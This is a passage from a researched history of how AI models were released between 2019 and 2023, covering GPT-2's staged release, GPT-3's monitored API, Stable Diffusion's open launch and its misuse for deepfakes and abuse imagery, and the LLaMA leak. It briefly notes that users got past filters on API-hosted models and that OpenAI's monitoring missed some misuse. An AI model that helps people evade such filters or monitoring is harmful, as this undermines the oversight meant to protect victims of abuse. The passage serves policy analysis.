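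A more common view was that researchers should explain the risks and leave the solutions to governments. An American researcher told Shevlane that stopping bad uses was a policy problem, which the research community could not possibly address. Others said that restraint was futile. A doctoral student in Canada expected everything he worked on to be "pretty harmful", but saw no point in stopping because someone else would do it. The academic custom of publishing resembles the policy of making rules only after harm, because both separate the people who build a technology from the people who deal with its effects. Shevlane notes that this is convenient for the builders. But there are also reasons for it beyond self-interest, since governments have powers over misuse that a laboratory lacks, and few experts in machine learning know much about election interference in East Africa.

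The argument was partly about cost. Researchers at Salesforce estimated that training GPT-2 had cost $250,000, while adapting a finished language model to a new task might cost $3. They concluded that a model's uses depend on the many people who adapt it, and that attention should not centre on the laboratory that trained it. A member of OpenAI's policy team started from the same contrast but argued that if only a few organisations can afford to train a model, they are the ones who can still influence how it is used, and they give up that influence when they upload the weights. The second inference is stronger, provided that training really is expensive, but training GPT-2 was not expensive enough to limit it to a few organisations.

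Salesforce also claimed to have found a better way to decide. Before releasing its model, it consulted the Partnership on AI, a body of companies and non-profit groups, and wrote that the consultation had drawn on values from across society. But a member of the Partnership's staff told Shevlane that the staff had supplied a list of questions, had not involved the member organisations and had not recommended release. Salesforce answered the questions privately and would not show Shevlane the answers.

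### The limits of a test on GPT-2

By November, withholding the full model protected very little, because larger language models were already public. OpenAI said it had kept to its plan to give other developers a complete example to learn from. Chip Huyen, an engineer at Nvidia, had said in August that staged release was not particularly useful for a model so easy to copy, but that it might set a precedent. That seems right, since OpenAI showed that a developer could publish a model in steps, share it with outsiders under contract and persuade some competitors to wait.

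The staged release did not show that evidence could stop a release. OpenAI wrote in August that misuse of the 774-million-parameter model or a partner's findings might change its plans, but it never specified what finding would be enough. It then learned that extremists could adapt GPT-2 and that its detector was not accurate enough to work alone, and it published the largest model anyway. This was probably the correct decision, given how easily others could copy the model. A more dangerous model would have tested whether OpenAI would halt at the second or third stage, and how long it could wait while competitors went ahead.

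The lack of observed misuse is also weak evidence about later systems. GPT-2's output strayed from the subject, and it took several attempts to get a good page, so a propagandist who could hire writers had little reason to use it. OpenAI expected misuse to become more likely as such models grew more reliable. Solaiman noted in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that staged releases still had no standard timetable, and that substantial research on social effects generally takes several weeks or months, and sometimes years.

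The cost of replicating a leading model rose before customs around release changed. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in May 2020, had over a hundred times as many weights as the largest GPT-2 and took over a hundred times as much computing to train. Few students could copy it with borrowed machines, and OpenAI offered it through its own servers without publishing the weights.

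## From GPT-3's gated access to the Stable Diffusion launch, 2020 to 2022

OpenAI published its paper on GPT-3 in May 2020 and began selling access to the model two weeks later through an application programming interface (API). A customer's program sent text to GPT-3 on OpenAI's computers and received the model's continuation, but OpenAI did not release the weights to the public. OpenAI now had to decide whom to serve and for what purpose, whereas with GPT-2 it had to decide which files to publish and when. It could later reverse any of its decisions about access to GPT-3.

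### Selling access to GPT-3

GPT-3 suited remote use better than earlier models did. To adapt an older model to a new task, developers usually trained it further, so they needed the weights. GPT-3 could often do a new task given a short instruction and an example or two. In one example from the paper, the prompt gave the French for "sea otter" and GPT-3 had to supply the French for "cheese". Few people could have run the model themselves anyway. Connor Leahy, who had tried to copy GPT-2 as a student, told Shevlane that the hardware would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars.

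When it launched the API, OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for not publishing the weights. Selling API access would help pay for its research, safety and policy work. The models were so expensive to run that only larger companies could have used downloaded weights. The API also let OpenAI respond to misuse by changing or ending a customer's access.

Shevlane's interviews suggest that the API began as an internal tool rather than a safety measure. An OpenAI employee told him that researchers built an internal version in early 2020 so that more colleagues could experiment with the model. Staff then realised that it might be good enough to sell. They also wanted to show Microsoft, which had invested $1 billion in 2019, that they could make money. In September 2020, OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's own products (OpenAI, 2020).

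The controls were real even though they had a commercial origin. A company that charges by the word has to keep the model on its own machines, know who its customers are and be able to cut them off, and it needs the same powers to police misuse. OpenAI reviewed each customer's product before launch. Its rules excluded products that posted to social media, targeted advertisements or dealt with people in sensitive settings such as psychiatry. Staff sometimes logged in to a customer's product and tried to misuse it. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, too many for people to read, so OpenAI also built software to flag certain kinds of text, such as political writing.

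This monitoring had mixed results. In April 2021 OpenAI noticed that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. It asked the game's makers to add a filter, and players complained that the filter also caught phrases like "8-year-old laptop". OpenAI did not catch Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley who borrowed a doctoral student's access in 2020 and posted GPT-3's self-help articles online as if a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a technology forum. The text itself was unobjectionable, and OpenAI could not see how Porr was presenting it.

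Shevlane argues that the API was a better tool than staged release for two reasons. It let OpenAI allow one use of a model and forbid another, whereas with GPT-2 the company could only publish or withhold a whole model. It also let OpenAI undo its mistakes, so the company could start with a small group and widen access as it learned. Tens of thousands of people applied for access during the private test. In November 2021, OpenAI removed the waiting list for developers in supported countries, citing progress with its safeguards (OpenAI, 2021).

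The arrangement also left OpenAI to judge its own product. It wrote the rules, enforced them and decided when to relax them, and it would lose money if it banned a use that customers had built businesses on. For start-ups that relied on GPT-3, OpenAI was a private gatekeeper of the kind Cerf had objected to. Academics could send prompts to the model but not examine its internal workings.

### EleutherAI's copies

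OpenAI's controls would work only until somebody published a comparable model. One employee told Shevlane that the company's lead was "tiny" and would last a year at best. Leahy and other volunteers had already begun work on a free replacement in July 2020, founding a group called EleutherAI on the chat service Discord. Stella Biderman, who became one of its leading researchers, later wrote in a statement for the US Senate that the founders felt the decision not to release GPT-3 had "stifled innovation" and research into the model's limits and biases.

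Unlike most academic laboratories, EleutherAI did nearly all its work in public, starting with the first discussions, and anyone could join. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, compared this with the development of Linux. They also acknowledged that volunteers lost interest, rivals could take ideas without giving credit, and nobody could check every public conversation for potentially dangerous information.

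EleutherAI released models with 2.7 billion and 6 billion weights in 2021 and one with 20 billion, about a ninth the size of GPT-3, in February 2022. The main obstacle was computing power. Google lent the group chips but could not spare enough, and by December 2020 the volunteers were ready to give up. CoreWeave, a former cryptocurrency-mining company that was moving into cloud computing, then offered to buy the hardware. It had no machine learning engineers, so EleutherAI would work out what equipment such models needed, and CoreWeave would rent similar equipment to paying customers. A company selling computing power had also helped pay for the open copy of GPT-2.

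EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model* sets out the group's case. It makes three main arguments:

1. Safety researchers without much money need large models to study, and some research requires the weights. GPT-3 had been in use without catastrophe, so models of its size were safe enough to release.
2. OpenAI did over 99 per cent of the damage when it published the paper, which showed that anyone with enough money could build such a model by making existing ones bigger. The most dangerous actors could afford to do so.
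3. Propaganda and deception were older problems that society had to solve anyway. Hiding language models behind a commercial API cost companies little and let them claim credit for safety.

The first argument is the best of the three, but it doesn't cover every model. EleutherAI wrote that it would not release a model of unprecedented size, such as one with a quadrillion weights, because nobody could know what it might do. It therefore accepted that a developer should sometimes withhold a model before anyone has shown that it causes harm. The second argument depends on who causes the harm. If the main danger is a hostile government, withholding the weights achieves little, because a government can train its own model. Withholding them achieves much more if the main danger is many people with grudges and home computers. Image models turned out to be good tools for such people, whereas EleutherAI's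 language models were poor ones.

### Licences, application forms and a waiting list

Two other groups published models of GPT-3's size in 2022 and tried to keep some control over them. BigScience, an international collaboration of hundreds of researchers, trained BLOOM on a French public supercomputer with a government grant. *BLOOM* (2022) reports that the model had 176 billion weights and was trained on text in 46 human languages and 13 programming languages. Anyone could download it, but BigScience (2022) attached a Responsible AI License (RAIL), which let people use, change and share the model for free if they avoided a list of forbidden uses and passed the same restrictions on to their own users.

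Such a licence depends on someone enforcing it. BigScience reserved the right to restrict misuse "remotely or otherwise", but had no technical means of reaching a copy on a stranger's computer. The RAIL Initiative's *BigScience Open RAIL-M License*, which introduces a later version for models of any kind, leaves enforcement to the licensor's discretion and concedes that the restrictions alone might not be enough. *Open RAIL M Unclear* (2023) raises the more basic problem of who can sue. Suppose BigScience publishes a model, a company improves it, and a stranger uses the improved version to harass someone. The victim, BigScience and the company might each have a right to sue the stranger, or only one of them might. The licence could still influence companies with lawyers and reputations, but was unlikely to deter an anonymous harasser.

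In May 2022, Meta's researchers announced a family of language models in *OPT* (Zhang, Roller and colleagues, 2022). They published the smaller models but asked people to apply for the largest, OPT-175B, which they offered under a non-commercial licence to researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry. They wanted more people to study such models, and noted that every group that trained its own would use a great deal of energy. They estimated that training OPT-175B had caused 75 tons of carbon emissions, compared with 500 for GPT-3.

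Zhang and colleagues also reported that OPT-175B was more likely than GPT-3 to produce toxic text. They knew of methods to reduce this but left them out because they were trying to replicate GPT-3, and they called the technology "premature for commercial deployment". The application form was therefore an important safeguard, but Meta had to trust every successful applicant not to share the weights. Meta took the same approach with LLaMA the following year, and the weights leaked.

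OpenAI also limited access at first to DALL-E 2, which made pictures from written descriptions, as it had with GPT-3. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E now available without waitlist* (2022), the company started with 200 artists, researchers and trusted users in the spring, then admitted 1,000 people a week. By late September, when it opened the service to everyone, it had 1.5 million users making over two million images a day. OpenAI credited the wider access to improvements in its filters, which rejected requests for sexual or violent images. It did not mention that Stable Diffusion had by then been free to download for five weeks, but competition probably influenced the timing.

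| Model | Who could use it in 2022 | Main control on use |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | Customers, through OpenAI's servers | Review of products, monitoring, loss of access |
| EleutherAI's models | Anyone, by download | None beyond ordinary open-source terms |
| OPT-175B | Approved researchers, by download | Application and non-commercial licence |
| BLOOM | Anyone, by download | Licence with forbidden uses |
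| DALL-E 2 | Invited users, then anyone, through OpenAI's servers | Filters, monitoring, loss of access |
| Stable Diffusion | Anyone, by download, from 22 August | Licence with forbidden uses, removable filter |

### Who built Stable Diffusion

Stable Diffusion came out of a university laboratory, and Stability AI, a London start-up founded by the former hedge-fund manager Emad Mostaque, paid for the computing. The company's *Stable Diffusion Launch Announcement* credits Robin Rombach of LMU Munich and Patrick Esser of the creative-software company Runway with leading the work. They built on a method they had already published. EleutherAI, which Stability AI also supported, and the German non-profit LAION helped.

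A diffusion model learns from pictures to which its developers have added random noise. It learns to predict the noise so that a program can subtract it. To make a new picture, the program starts with pure noise and removes a little at a time, guided at each step by the user's description. Because this is slow on full-sized pictures, Rombach and Esser's method first compresses a picture of 512 by 512 pixels into a smaller grid with about one forty-eighth as many numbers. The model works on this grid, and a decoder turns the result into a full-sized picture.

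This made the model unusually cheap to train and run. It had about a billion weights, fewer than the largest GPT-2, and fitted into a file of a few gigabytes. Mostaque put the training cost at about $600,000, for 150,000 hours of Nvidia A100 chip time. The model needed 6.9 gigabytes of graphics card memory, so it could run on cards that many video game players already owned, and it produced a picture in a few seconds. OpenAI could rely on the cost of running GPT-3 to keep most people dependent on its servers, but many people could run Stable Diffusion on their own computers.

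The training images came from LAION-5B, a list of nearly six billion image web addresses, each with its accompanying text. The developers concentrated on a subset that another model had scored as beautiful, based on ratings from early testers of Stable Diffusion. Neither LAION nor Stability AI asked the artists and photographers for permission.

In October 2021, Abeba Birhane, Vinay Uday Prabhu and Emmanuel Kahembwe examined LAION-400M, a smaller predecessor of the dataset used to train Stable Diffusion, and found pornography, images of rape and racist material. ActuIA, a French publication on AI, mentioned these problems in its coverage of Stable Diffusion's launch and presented Stability AI's filter as a response to them.

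### Twelve days from researchers to everyone

Stability AI first offered Stable Diffusion to researchers, around 10 August 2022, and said a public release would follow soon. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) put the number of researchers at just over a thousand. Over 10,000 other people were testing the model through Stability AI's own service and making 1.7 million images a day.

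Somebody leaked the weights almost as soon as the restricted stage began, and users of 4chan, an anonymous message board, started making pornographic images of celebrities. The AI Incident Database's *Stable Diffusion Abused by 4chan Users to Deepfake Celebrity Porn* dates the incident to 17 August. Stability AI therefore had evidence of one of the main harms when it went ahead with the public launch five days later. The leak had weakened the case for waiting, since determined users already had the weights, but the official release brought them to a far larger audience.

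On 22 August anyone could download the weights, the code and a description of the model's limitations. In *Stable Diffusion is a really big deal*, developer Simon Willison (2022) wrote that the crucial difference from DALL-E 2 was that "they released the whole thing". The licence, adapted from BLOOM's, allowed commercial use and banned specified harmful uses. In *Stable Diffusion Public Release*, Stability AI told users that ethical and legal use was "your responsibility". The package included a classifier that blocked images it classed as unsuitable. Users could adjust its settings, as Stability AI noted, or remove it.

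Mostaque's main defense of the release was that he trusted people and the community more than a "centralized, unelected entity" in control of powerful technology, as he told the *New York Times*. He thought other companies were condescending to the public. He accepted that some users would make unpleasant things, but held them responsible for what they did. He also expected the technology to become common whatever Stability AI decided.

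Mostaque also had a commercial reason to release the model. Stability AI sold image generation through its own website, DreamStudio, and planned to sell access to businesses. Giving the model away made the little-known start-up famous within weeks, and in October 2022 it announced $101 million in funding. The publicity was worth more than the later revenue. Stability AI began charging companies for commercial use of its newer models in December 2023, and Mostaque resigned in March 2024 while the company was short of money.

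### What other people built

Outside developers improved Stable Diffusion much faster than one company could have. Within weeks they had made simple programs for running it at home, versions for Apple computers and extensions for image editors. In December 2022 two hobbyists adapted it to generate music by training it on spectrograms, which are images of sound. In early 2023 researchers at Stanford published ControlNet, which let users fix the composition of an image with a sketch or a human pose. Artists had wanted this kind of control, and DALL-E 2's users could not have added it themselves. Stability AI later claimed 150 million downloads of its models and estimated that its image models accounted for up to 80 per cent of all AI-generated imagery. The second figure is hard to check because nobody can count the images made on private computers, but the model was certainly widely used.

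The same openness produced better tools for abuse. In August 2022 Google researchers described DreamBooth, a way to teach an image model to depict a particular person or object from a few photographs. They did not publish their code, but outsiders had a version working with Stable Diffusion within about a month. Some people used it to put themselves in paintings, and others to make sexual pictures of women they knew.

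In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) found nearly 35,000 downloadable model variants made to imitate identifiable people, mostly based on Stable Diffusion or on Flux, a later model by some of the same developers. Of these variants, 96 per cent imitated women. Users had downloaded the variants almost 15 million times since late 2022. A person could make one with about 20 photographs and 15 minutes on a powerful home computer. Many of the makers advertised their variants for sexual use, which the licences forbade. Some variants were probably harmless, and a download does not prove that someone made a sexual image.

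### Eshoo's letter

Anna Eshoo, a Democratic member of Congress from Silicon Valley, was the first prominent American politician to call for action against the release. In September 2022 she wrote to the president's national security adviser and the White House science office. She described pictures of beaten Asian women and pornography of real people, and thought users were probably making sexual images of children. She quoted a message in which Mostaque told testers who wanted to make sexual or offensive pictures to do it on their own hardware after the release. She called such models "dual-use tools", a phrase the Montreal AI Ethics Institute highlighted in its commentary. She asked officials to consider export controls, the kind of law the government had used against Bernstein's encryption program.

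Eshoo supported wider access to AI and had proposed a public computing service for researchers. She went too far in claiming that Stability AI had taken no discernible steps to prevent misuse, since the company had supplied a licence and a filter. But she was right that neither would stop someone who wanted to get round it.

The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Moral Panic Over Open-Source Generative AI* (2022) was a reply by Ryan Khurana, who worked for a company that sold AI-generated art. He wrote that government should punish people who use a tool illegally rather than restrict the tool, as it does with Photoshop, and that early restrictions would stop new companies from forming. This is the standard argument for acting only after harm occurs, and its usual weakness is that anonymous culprits are hard to punish. The comparison with Photoshop is also loose, because each convincing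 fake takes some skill and time to make in Photoshop, while Stable Diffusion could make hundreds overnight.

The government did not restrict the model. Eshoo wrote again in October about AI and biological weapons, citing Stable Diffusion as an example of a release without proper safeguards. Congress acted on sexual images only after harm had been proven, nearly three years after the model's release. The Take It Down Act of May 2025 made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave websites a year to set up a system for removing such images within 48 hours of a request.

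### The users' revolt against version 2

Stability AI, which had argued against central control, became more cautious after the letter. In October 2022 its chief information officer, Daniel Jeffries, said the company was holding back version 1.5 after hearing from regulators and the public that it should do more to prevent illegal use. Runway, which had helped develop the model and had its own right to publish it, released it anyway on 20 October. Stability AI asked the hosting site Hugging Face to take it down, then withdrew the request.

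Stability AI made a more serious attempt with version 2 in November, removing most sexual images from the training data so that the model would be less able to make them. Users would find this harder to undo than a filter, which they could switch off. Mostaque told users that a model anyone could download should not be able to depict both children and sexual content, since people could combine the two. The company also replaced an OpenAI component that interpreted the user's words, and the new one responded less well to the names of artists and celebrities.

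Many users complained angrily that Stability AI had censored the model, that it drew human bodies badly and that it could no longer imitate their favourite artists. Some of this was fair, because the filter was so strict that it removed many ordinary pictures of people. *Stable Diffusion’s push to develop A.I. ‘art’ technology is like a sprint* (Meyer, 2022), a *Fortune* newsletter published that week, compared the company's progress to a sprint down a tightrope. Stability AI relaxed the filter in version 2.1 two weeks later, but much of the community stayed with version 1.5 and built its tools around it.

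Releasing early and fixing later had worked for Linux because users wanted the fixes. Many Stable Diffusion users thought the corrected version was worse, and they already had a copy of the earlier one.

### The artists' lawsuits

Artists had objected from the start. By September 2022 people had used the name of Greg Rutkowski, a Polish fantasy painter, in about 93,000 prompts, and he worried that imitations would bury his own work in search results. In January 2023 the illustrators Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz filed suit in California against Stability AI and two other companies. Getty Images, which licenses photographs, sued Stability AI in London and the United States. Some of the model's pictures included a distorted version of Getty's watermark.

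The courts have not settled the main question of whether a developer may train on copyrighted pictures without permission. In California, Judge William Orrick dismissed most of the artists' claims in October 2023 but let them amend their complaint. In August 2024 he allowed their main copyright claims to proceed, including the claim that Stability AI had encouraged infringement by distributing the model. The case was still awaiting trial at the start of 2026.

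During the 2025 trial in London, Getty dropped its claim about training because it could not show that the training had taken place in Britain. That November the High Court rejected its remaining copyright claim, holding that the model's weights were not an "infringing copy" because they did not store the photographs. Getty won only a narrow trademark claim about the watermarks, though the judge gave it permission to appeal on the copyright point. If the copyright ruling stands, a company can distribute a model in Britain with little copyright risk if it trains the model elsewhere.

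### Abuse material in the training data

In December 2023, sixteen months after the launch, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory published *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, which reported suspected child sexual abuse material (CSAM) in the LAION-5B dataset. He could not legally look through the dataset for such images himself, so he used LAION's own scores to find images likely to be sexual, then compared them with child-protection organisations' databases of digital fingerprints of known abuse images. He also used software to find similar pictures. He identified 3,226 suspected entries, and outside organisations, chiefly the Canadian Centre for Child Protection, confirmed 1,008.

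These images were a tiny share of the dataset's nearly six billion, and Thiel did not conclude that they were the main reason the model could produce abusive pictures. A model that has learned what children look like and what sexual images look like can combine the two. The count was probably too low, because many links had gone dead and fingerprint databases contain only images that someone has reported. Thiel recommended that websites stop distributing models based on version 1.5 that lacked safeguards. LAION took the dataset offline that month and published a cleaned version in August 2024 with 2,236 links removed. Runway deleted its copy of version 1.5 from Hugging Face at about the same time, but other people had posted copies long before.

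Criminals were already using image models by then. In one month of 2023, the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse material, counted over 20,000 AI-generated images on one hidden forum. Its analysts examined about 11,000 of them and judged nearly 3,000 to be criminal. The charity also found 3,440 AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, up from 13 in 2024. These figures cover many models, and nobody can say how many of the images came from Stable Diffusion, but the charity found that offenders preferred models they could run privately.

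Keeping the weights private does not prevent such harm if the company running the model allows it. In the weeks around New Year 2026, users of Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, made sexualised pictures of real women from photographs on the social network X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that they made about three million sexualised images in eleven days, including some 23,000 that appeared to show children. xAI was slow to act, but restricted the feature under pressure from several governments. Stability AI could not have done the same for the copies of Stable Diffusion on its users' computers.

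### Would an outside review have helped?

The Stable Diffusion launch drew on all four strands of permissionless innovation, though not equally. Mostaque mainly argued in public that no gatekeeper should stop people from building. Rombach and Esser had a more ordinary reason to publish, which was that academic scientists customarily do so. After the release, Khurana argued for setting rules once harm had occurred. The promise to fix problems later was the weakest strand, because version 2 failed to replace the version people already had. Releasing the model in August 2022 served both Stability AI's commercial interest and its principles, so the launch alone cannot show which mattered more.

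An outside reviewer would easily have predicted that people would use Stable Diffusion to make sexual images of real people. ETCentric's report on 18 August had already warned of fake images of public figures, and 4chan users were making them. A reviewer who could only advise would have told Stability AI what it already knew, so review would have made a difference only if the reviewer could delay the release or require changes to the model.

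The abuse material in LAION-5B is a better argument for review, because Stability AI apparently did not know about it. But a reviewer who tested only the finished model would probably have missed it. Finding it required checking the training data against the fingerprint databases. This was possible in 2022, and the warnings about LAION-400M gave good reason to do it. Testing whether a model can produce abuse images is also legally difficult, because making them is a crime even for a tester. The British government did not propose an exemption for authorised testers until November 2025.

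Review before release would have helped the artists less. An examiner could have reported that the model imitated living painters and reproduced watermarks, but could not have decided a copyright question that courts were still considering years later. The examiner also could not have tested tools like DreamBooth for Stable Diffusion, which other people built after the release, though a careful examiner would have warned that users could train the model on new faces.

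The most useful change a reviewer could have demanded was the one Stability AI made in November, removing sexual images from the training data. It would have made the model worse at drawing people, and users could have restored some of that ability with further training. But if Stability AI had done this before the August release, users would have had no unfiltered version to go back to. A reviewer would have needed authority over both Stability AI and Runway, and access to the model before the researchers got it, since the weights leaked within about a week.

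## The LLaMA leak and Meta's move to open release, 2023

Nearly three months after the Stable Diffusion launch, Meta put a language model called Galactica online, then took it down within three days. A team of eight had trained it on data that included 48 million scientific papers, and Meta advertised it as a tool for summarising research, solving mathematical problems and writing encyclopaedia articles. Goldman (2024) recounted in *How Mark Zuckerberg has fully rebuilt Meta around Llama* that visitors got Galactica to write about the benefits of eating crushed glass, and that it cited papers that did not exist. Michael Black, a director at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, tested it on subjects he knew and thought it was dangerous because its mistakes sounded authoritative. Andrew Ng (2022) defended the researchers in *What the AI Community Can Learn from the Galactica Incident*.

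On 17 November 2022 the team paused the demonstration. According to *Meta Halts Academic Paper Generator AI Demo After 3 Days* (2022), this meant that researchers would now have to ask for the models, but The Conversation noted that anyone could still get the code, and Meta (2022) offered all five sizes for download on Hugging Face. Meta had therefore switched off the only version it could monitor or correct, while the weights remained available.

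Meta's researchers explained the failure in different ways. Ross Taylor, Galactica's lead author, blamed overwork in remarks that Willison (2023) reposted. He said other teams building such models had about ten times as many people, and that his team had put a raw model online "without checks", trusting four disclaimers to explain its faults. Joelle Pineau, who led Meta's AI research, told VentureBeat (2023) that the public had expected a product when Meta was offering a research project, and that Meta should have supplied a guide to responsible use. Yann LeCun, the company's chief AI scientist, was less contrite. When asked why Meta's next model required an application form, he answered that people "threw vitriol at our face" the last time Meta made a model available to everyone.

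### LLaMA and the torrent

Meta's researchers in Paris built the next model. According to The New York Times (2023), the legal and policy teams resisted when the researchers asked to publish it openly. The teams reminded executives of the uproar over hate speech and misinformation on Facebook, and Jennifer Newstead, the chief legal officer, warned the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, that open release could attract regulators' attention. Zuckerberg wanted a quick answer to ChatGPT, which OpenAI had launched two weeks after Galactica.

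Meta's *Introducing LLaMA* (2023), published on 24 February, announced a restricted release of models with 7, 13, 33 and 65 billion parameters under a non-commercial licence. Researchers in universities, government, civil society and industry could apply for access, and Meta would decide case by case.

Meta had used the same arrangement for OPT-175B, but LLaMA was much more useful to outsiders. Meta had trained fairly small models on unusually large amounts of text, up to 1.4 trillion words and pieces of words. This makes training more expensive but gives a better model for the same running cost. The researchers reported, in a passage Willison quoted in *Introducing LLaMA*, that the 13-billion-parameter version beat GPT-3 on most tests and could run on a single graphics processor.

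About a week later, a user called "llamanon" posted a torrent of the weights on 4chan. Torrents let people download a file from one another's computers, so Meta had no central server to shut down. Someone then proposed adding the link to LLaMA's page on GitHub, a site for sharing code. They wanted to put it beside Meta's application form and suggested using the torrent to "save bandwidth", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks*.

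Meta kept the form. A spokesperson acknowledged that some people had tried to get round the approval process, but said the strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness" (CyberScoop, *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*). The company also told reporters that it would continue its open research (Fortune, 2023).

Meta sent takedown requests. On 20 March its agents asked GitHub to remove llama-dl, a tool for downloading the weights, claiming that Meta owned the copyright in LLaMA. GitHub applied Meta's notice (2023) to the project and all its copies, 403 repositories altogether. But the torrents remained, and the copyright claim was uncertain because copyright protects human authorship and a training program had calculated the weights. Plagiarism Today's *3 Count* summarised a report that Meta was relying on copyright to protect LLaMA while opposing its application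 to AI elsewhere.

### Why the application form failed

Meta gave complete working copies of LLaMA to about 4,000 outside researchers, by The New York Times's count. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of passing it on, the chance that at least one would do so was 98 per cent. Careful vetting could lower the individual risk, but one mistake was enough for the model to leak.

The recipients also had little to fear. They had accepted a licence, but Meta never publicly named the person who leaked the weights, and because the licence was non-commercial, it had no obvious financial loss to sue over. Meta received more than 100,000 requests for access, many from people in a research culture where colleagues normally shared models without delay. LeCun had added to the confusion by announcing that Meta released its models to researchers under the GPL, a free-software licence that lets users pass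 on copies, although for LLaMA the GPL covered only the code.

Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that LLaMA had ended up "in the worst place of all", still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious person who looked for it. He was right about the restriction, which now kept law firms and hospitals that respected the licence from using LLaMA in their business but did not stop fraudsters from using it.

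### Laptops, Alpaca and Vicuna

Outside developers soon made LLaMA smaller, easier to instruct and cheaper to adapt.

| Project | Date in 2023 | Reported cost | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| llama.cpp | 10 March | One programmer's time | Ran LLaMA on a laptop |
| Alpaca | 13 March | Under $600 | Followed instructions |
| Vicuna | 30 March | About $300 for training | Held longer conversations |

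Georgi Gerganov, a Bulgarian programmer, wrote llama.cpp, which used quantisation to store each weight less precisely. Meta's file used 16 bits for each weight, so the smallest model took up about 13 gigabytes. At four bits the model lost some quality but needed only about four gigabytes, which fitted in an ordinary laptop's memory. Within days other people had the model running very slowly on a phone and on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. Willison called this the "Stable Diffusion moment" for language models in *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development*.

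LLaMA could continue a text but was bad at following instructions. At Stanford University, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, corrected this with training examples generated by one of OpenAI's models. They started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had the OpenAI model produce 52,000 more in the same style. This cost less than $500, according to Futurism. They then trained the smallest LLaMA on the examples for three hours on eight Nvidia A100 chips, for less than $100. In a blind comparison by five of the researchers, Alpaca won 90 times and OpenAI's model 89 times. The test was very small, and the judges had worked on Alpaca themselves.

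The Stanford team put a demonstration of Alpaca online but withdrew it about a week later, citing hosting costs and inadequate content filters. Alpaca also made up facts. The code stayed public, and The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023) described a version by a recent graduate, Eric J. Wang, that could run on a $55 Raspberry Pi. The Stanford Daily found that more than 2,400 people had copied the Alpaca code by early April.

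Researchers from Berkeley and three other universities made Vicuna by training the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted online. They reported that it reached 90 per cent of ChatGPT's quality, but they used another OpenAI model, GPT-4, as the judge and called the test unscientific. By mid-April, other researchers had already combined Vicuna with a model that interprets images to make LLaVA, and Willison (2023), in *LLaVA*, was impressed by the results.

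The low prices were accurate but excluded the most expensive part, training the underlying model. Alpaca took 24 chip-hours to train, while Meta had used about 82,000 to train the model it was built on and about a million to train the largest LLaMA. These projects showed that anyone could cheaply adapt a good model once a rich company had paid to build it.

### The Google memo

On 4 May the research firm SemiAnalysis published a leaked memo by a Google engineer, later identified as Luke Sernau, under the title *We Have No Moat, And Neither Does OpenAI*. A moat is an advantage that competitors cannot easily copy. Sernau argued that while Google and OpenAI watched each other, hobbyists had solved problems that both companies still considered unsolved, such as running a language model on a phone or adapting one in an evening. Because each experiment cost so little, thousands of people could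 try ideas and build on whatever worked, while large companies were slow to retrain giant models. He expected that customers would not pay for a restricted model when free ones were nearly as good. He thought Google should publish more of its own work. He also thought Meta had gained most from the LLaMA leak, because outsiders were now improving its technology for free.

The memo was one engineer's opinion, not Google's policy. Its evidence for how far the free models had caught up came largely from tests like Vicuna's. Later that month Arnav Gudibande and colleagues at Berkeley published *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, which examined models trained on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters at first thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT, but more careful tests showed that the models had learned its confident style and very little of its knowledge. The researchers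 concluded that the best way to improve an open model was to start with a better base model.

Open models roughly caught up, as Sernau had predicted. By July 2024, Meta's largest Llama 3 model matched or beat the best closed models on several tests, as Goldman reported. Open models caught up mainly because Meta spent billions of dollars on them, while hobbyists' cheap experiments contributed much less.

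### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 the leaders of the Senate's subcommittee on privacy and technology, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, sent Zuckerberg a US Senate letter (2023) about the leak. They argued that Meta should have foreseen the leak when it let so many people download LLaMA, that it seemed not to have meaningfully assessed the risk, and that it could no longer correct or withdraw the model. They asked how many researchers Meta had approved, how it had vetted them, and whether it had considered keeping LLaMA on its own servers.

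The senators acknowledged that open models let more people find and repair faults, allow research that closed systems do not, and could keep a few large companies from dominating AI. But they objected to the way Meta had released LLaMA.

Some of their evidence was weak. They complained that LLaMA, unlike ChatGPT, would write a note from a fraudster posing as someone's son and asking for money. But LLaMA was a raw model for researchers, whereas OpenAI had trained ChatGPT to refuse such requests. They claimed that women featured in 96 per cent of pornographic deepfakes, but the headline of the article they cited gave that figure as the share of deepfake videos that were pornographic. They were also partly wrong to say that Meta lacked forethought. Its lawyers had argued about misuse for weeks, although the concerns that The New York Times described were largely about blame and regulators. Their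 best point was that Meta could do very little about a copy of LLaMA, whereas OpenAI could respond when people misused ChatGPT.

VentureBeat quoted experts who saw the letter as a threat to open-source AI. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, had already taken the opposing view in March in *The LLaMA is out of the bag* (2023). They doubted that the leak would cause a flood of disinformation, because writing false stories was already easy and the hard part was getting people to read and believe them. They also cited research showing that users could get past the filters on models behind an API. They worried more about personalised conversations in which a model adapts its deception to one victim, and they acknowledged that malware could change their minds. *Runaway LLaMA* (2023), in Ng's newsletter, likewise concluded that open models had so far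 done more good than harm.

### Later evidence on misuse

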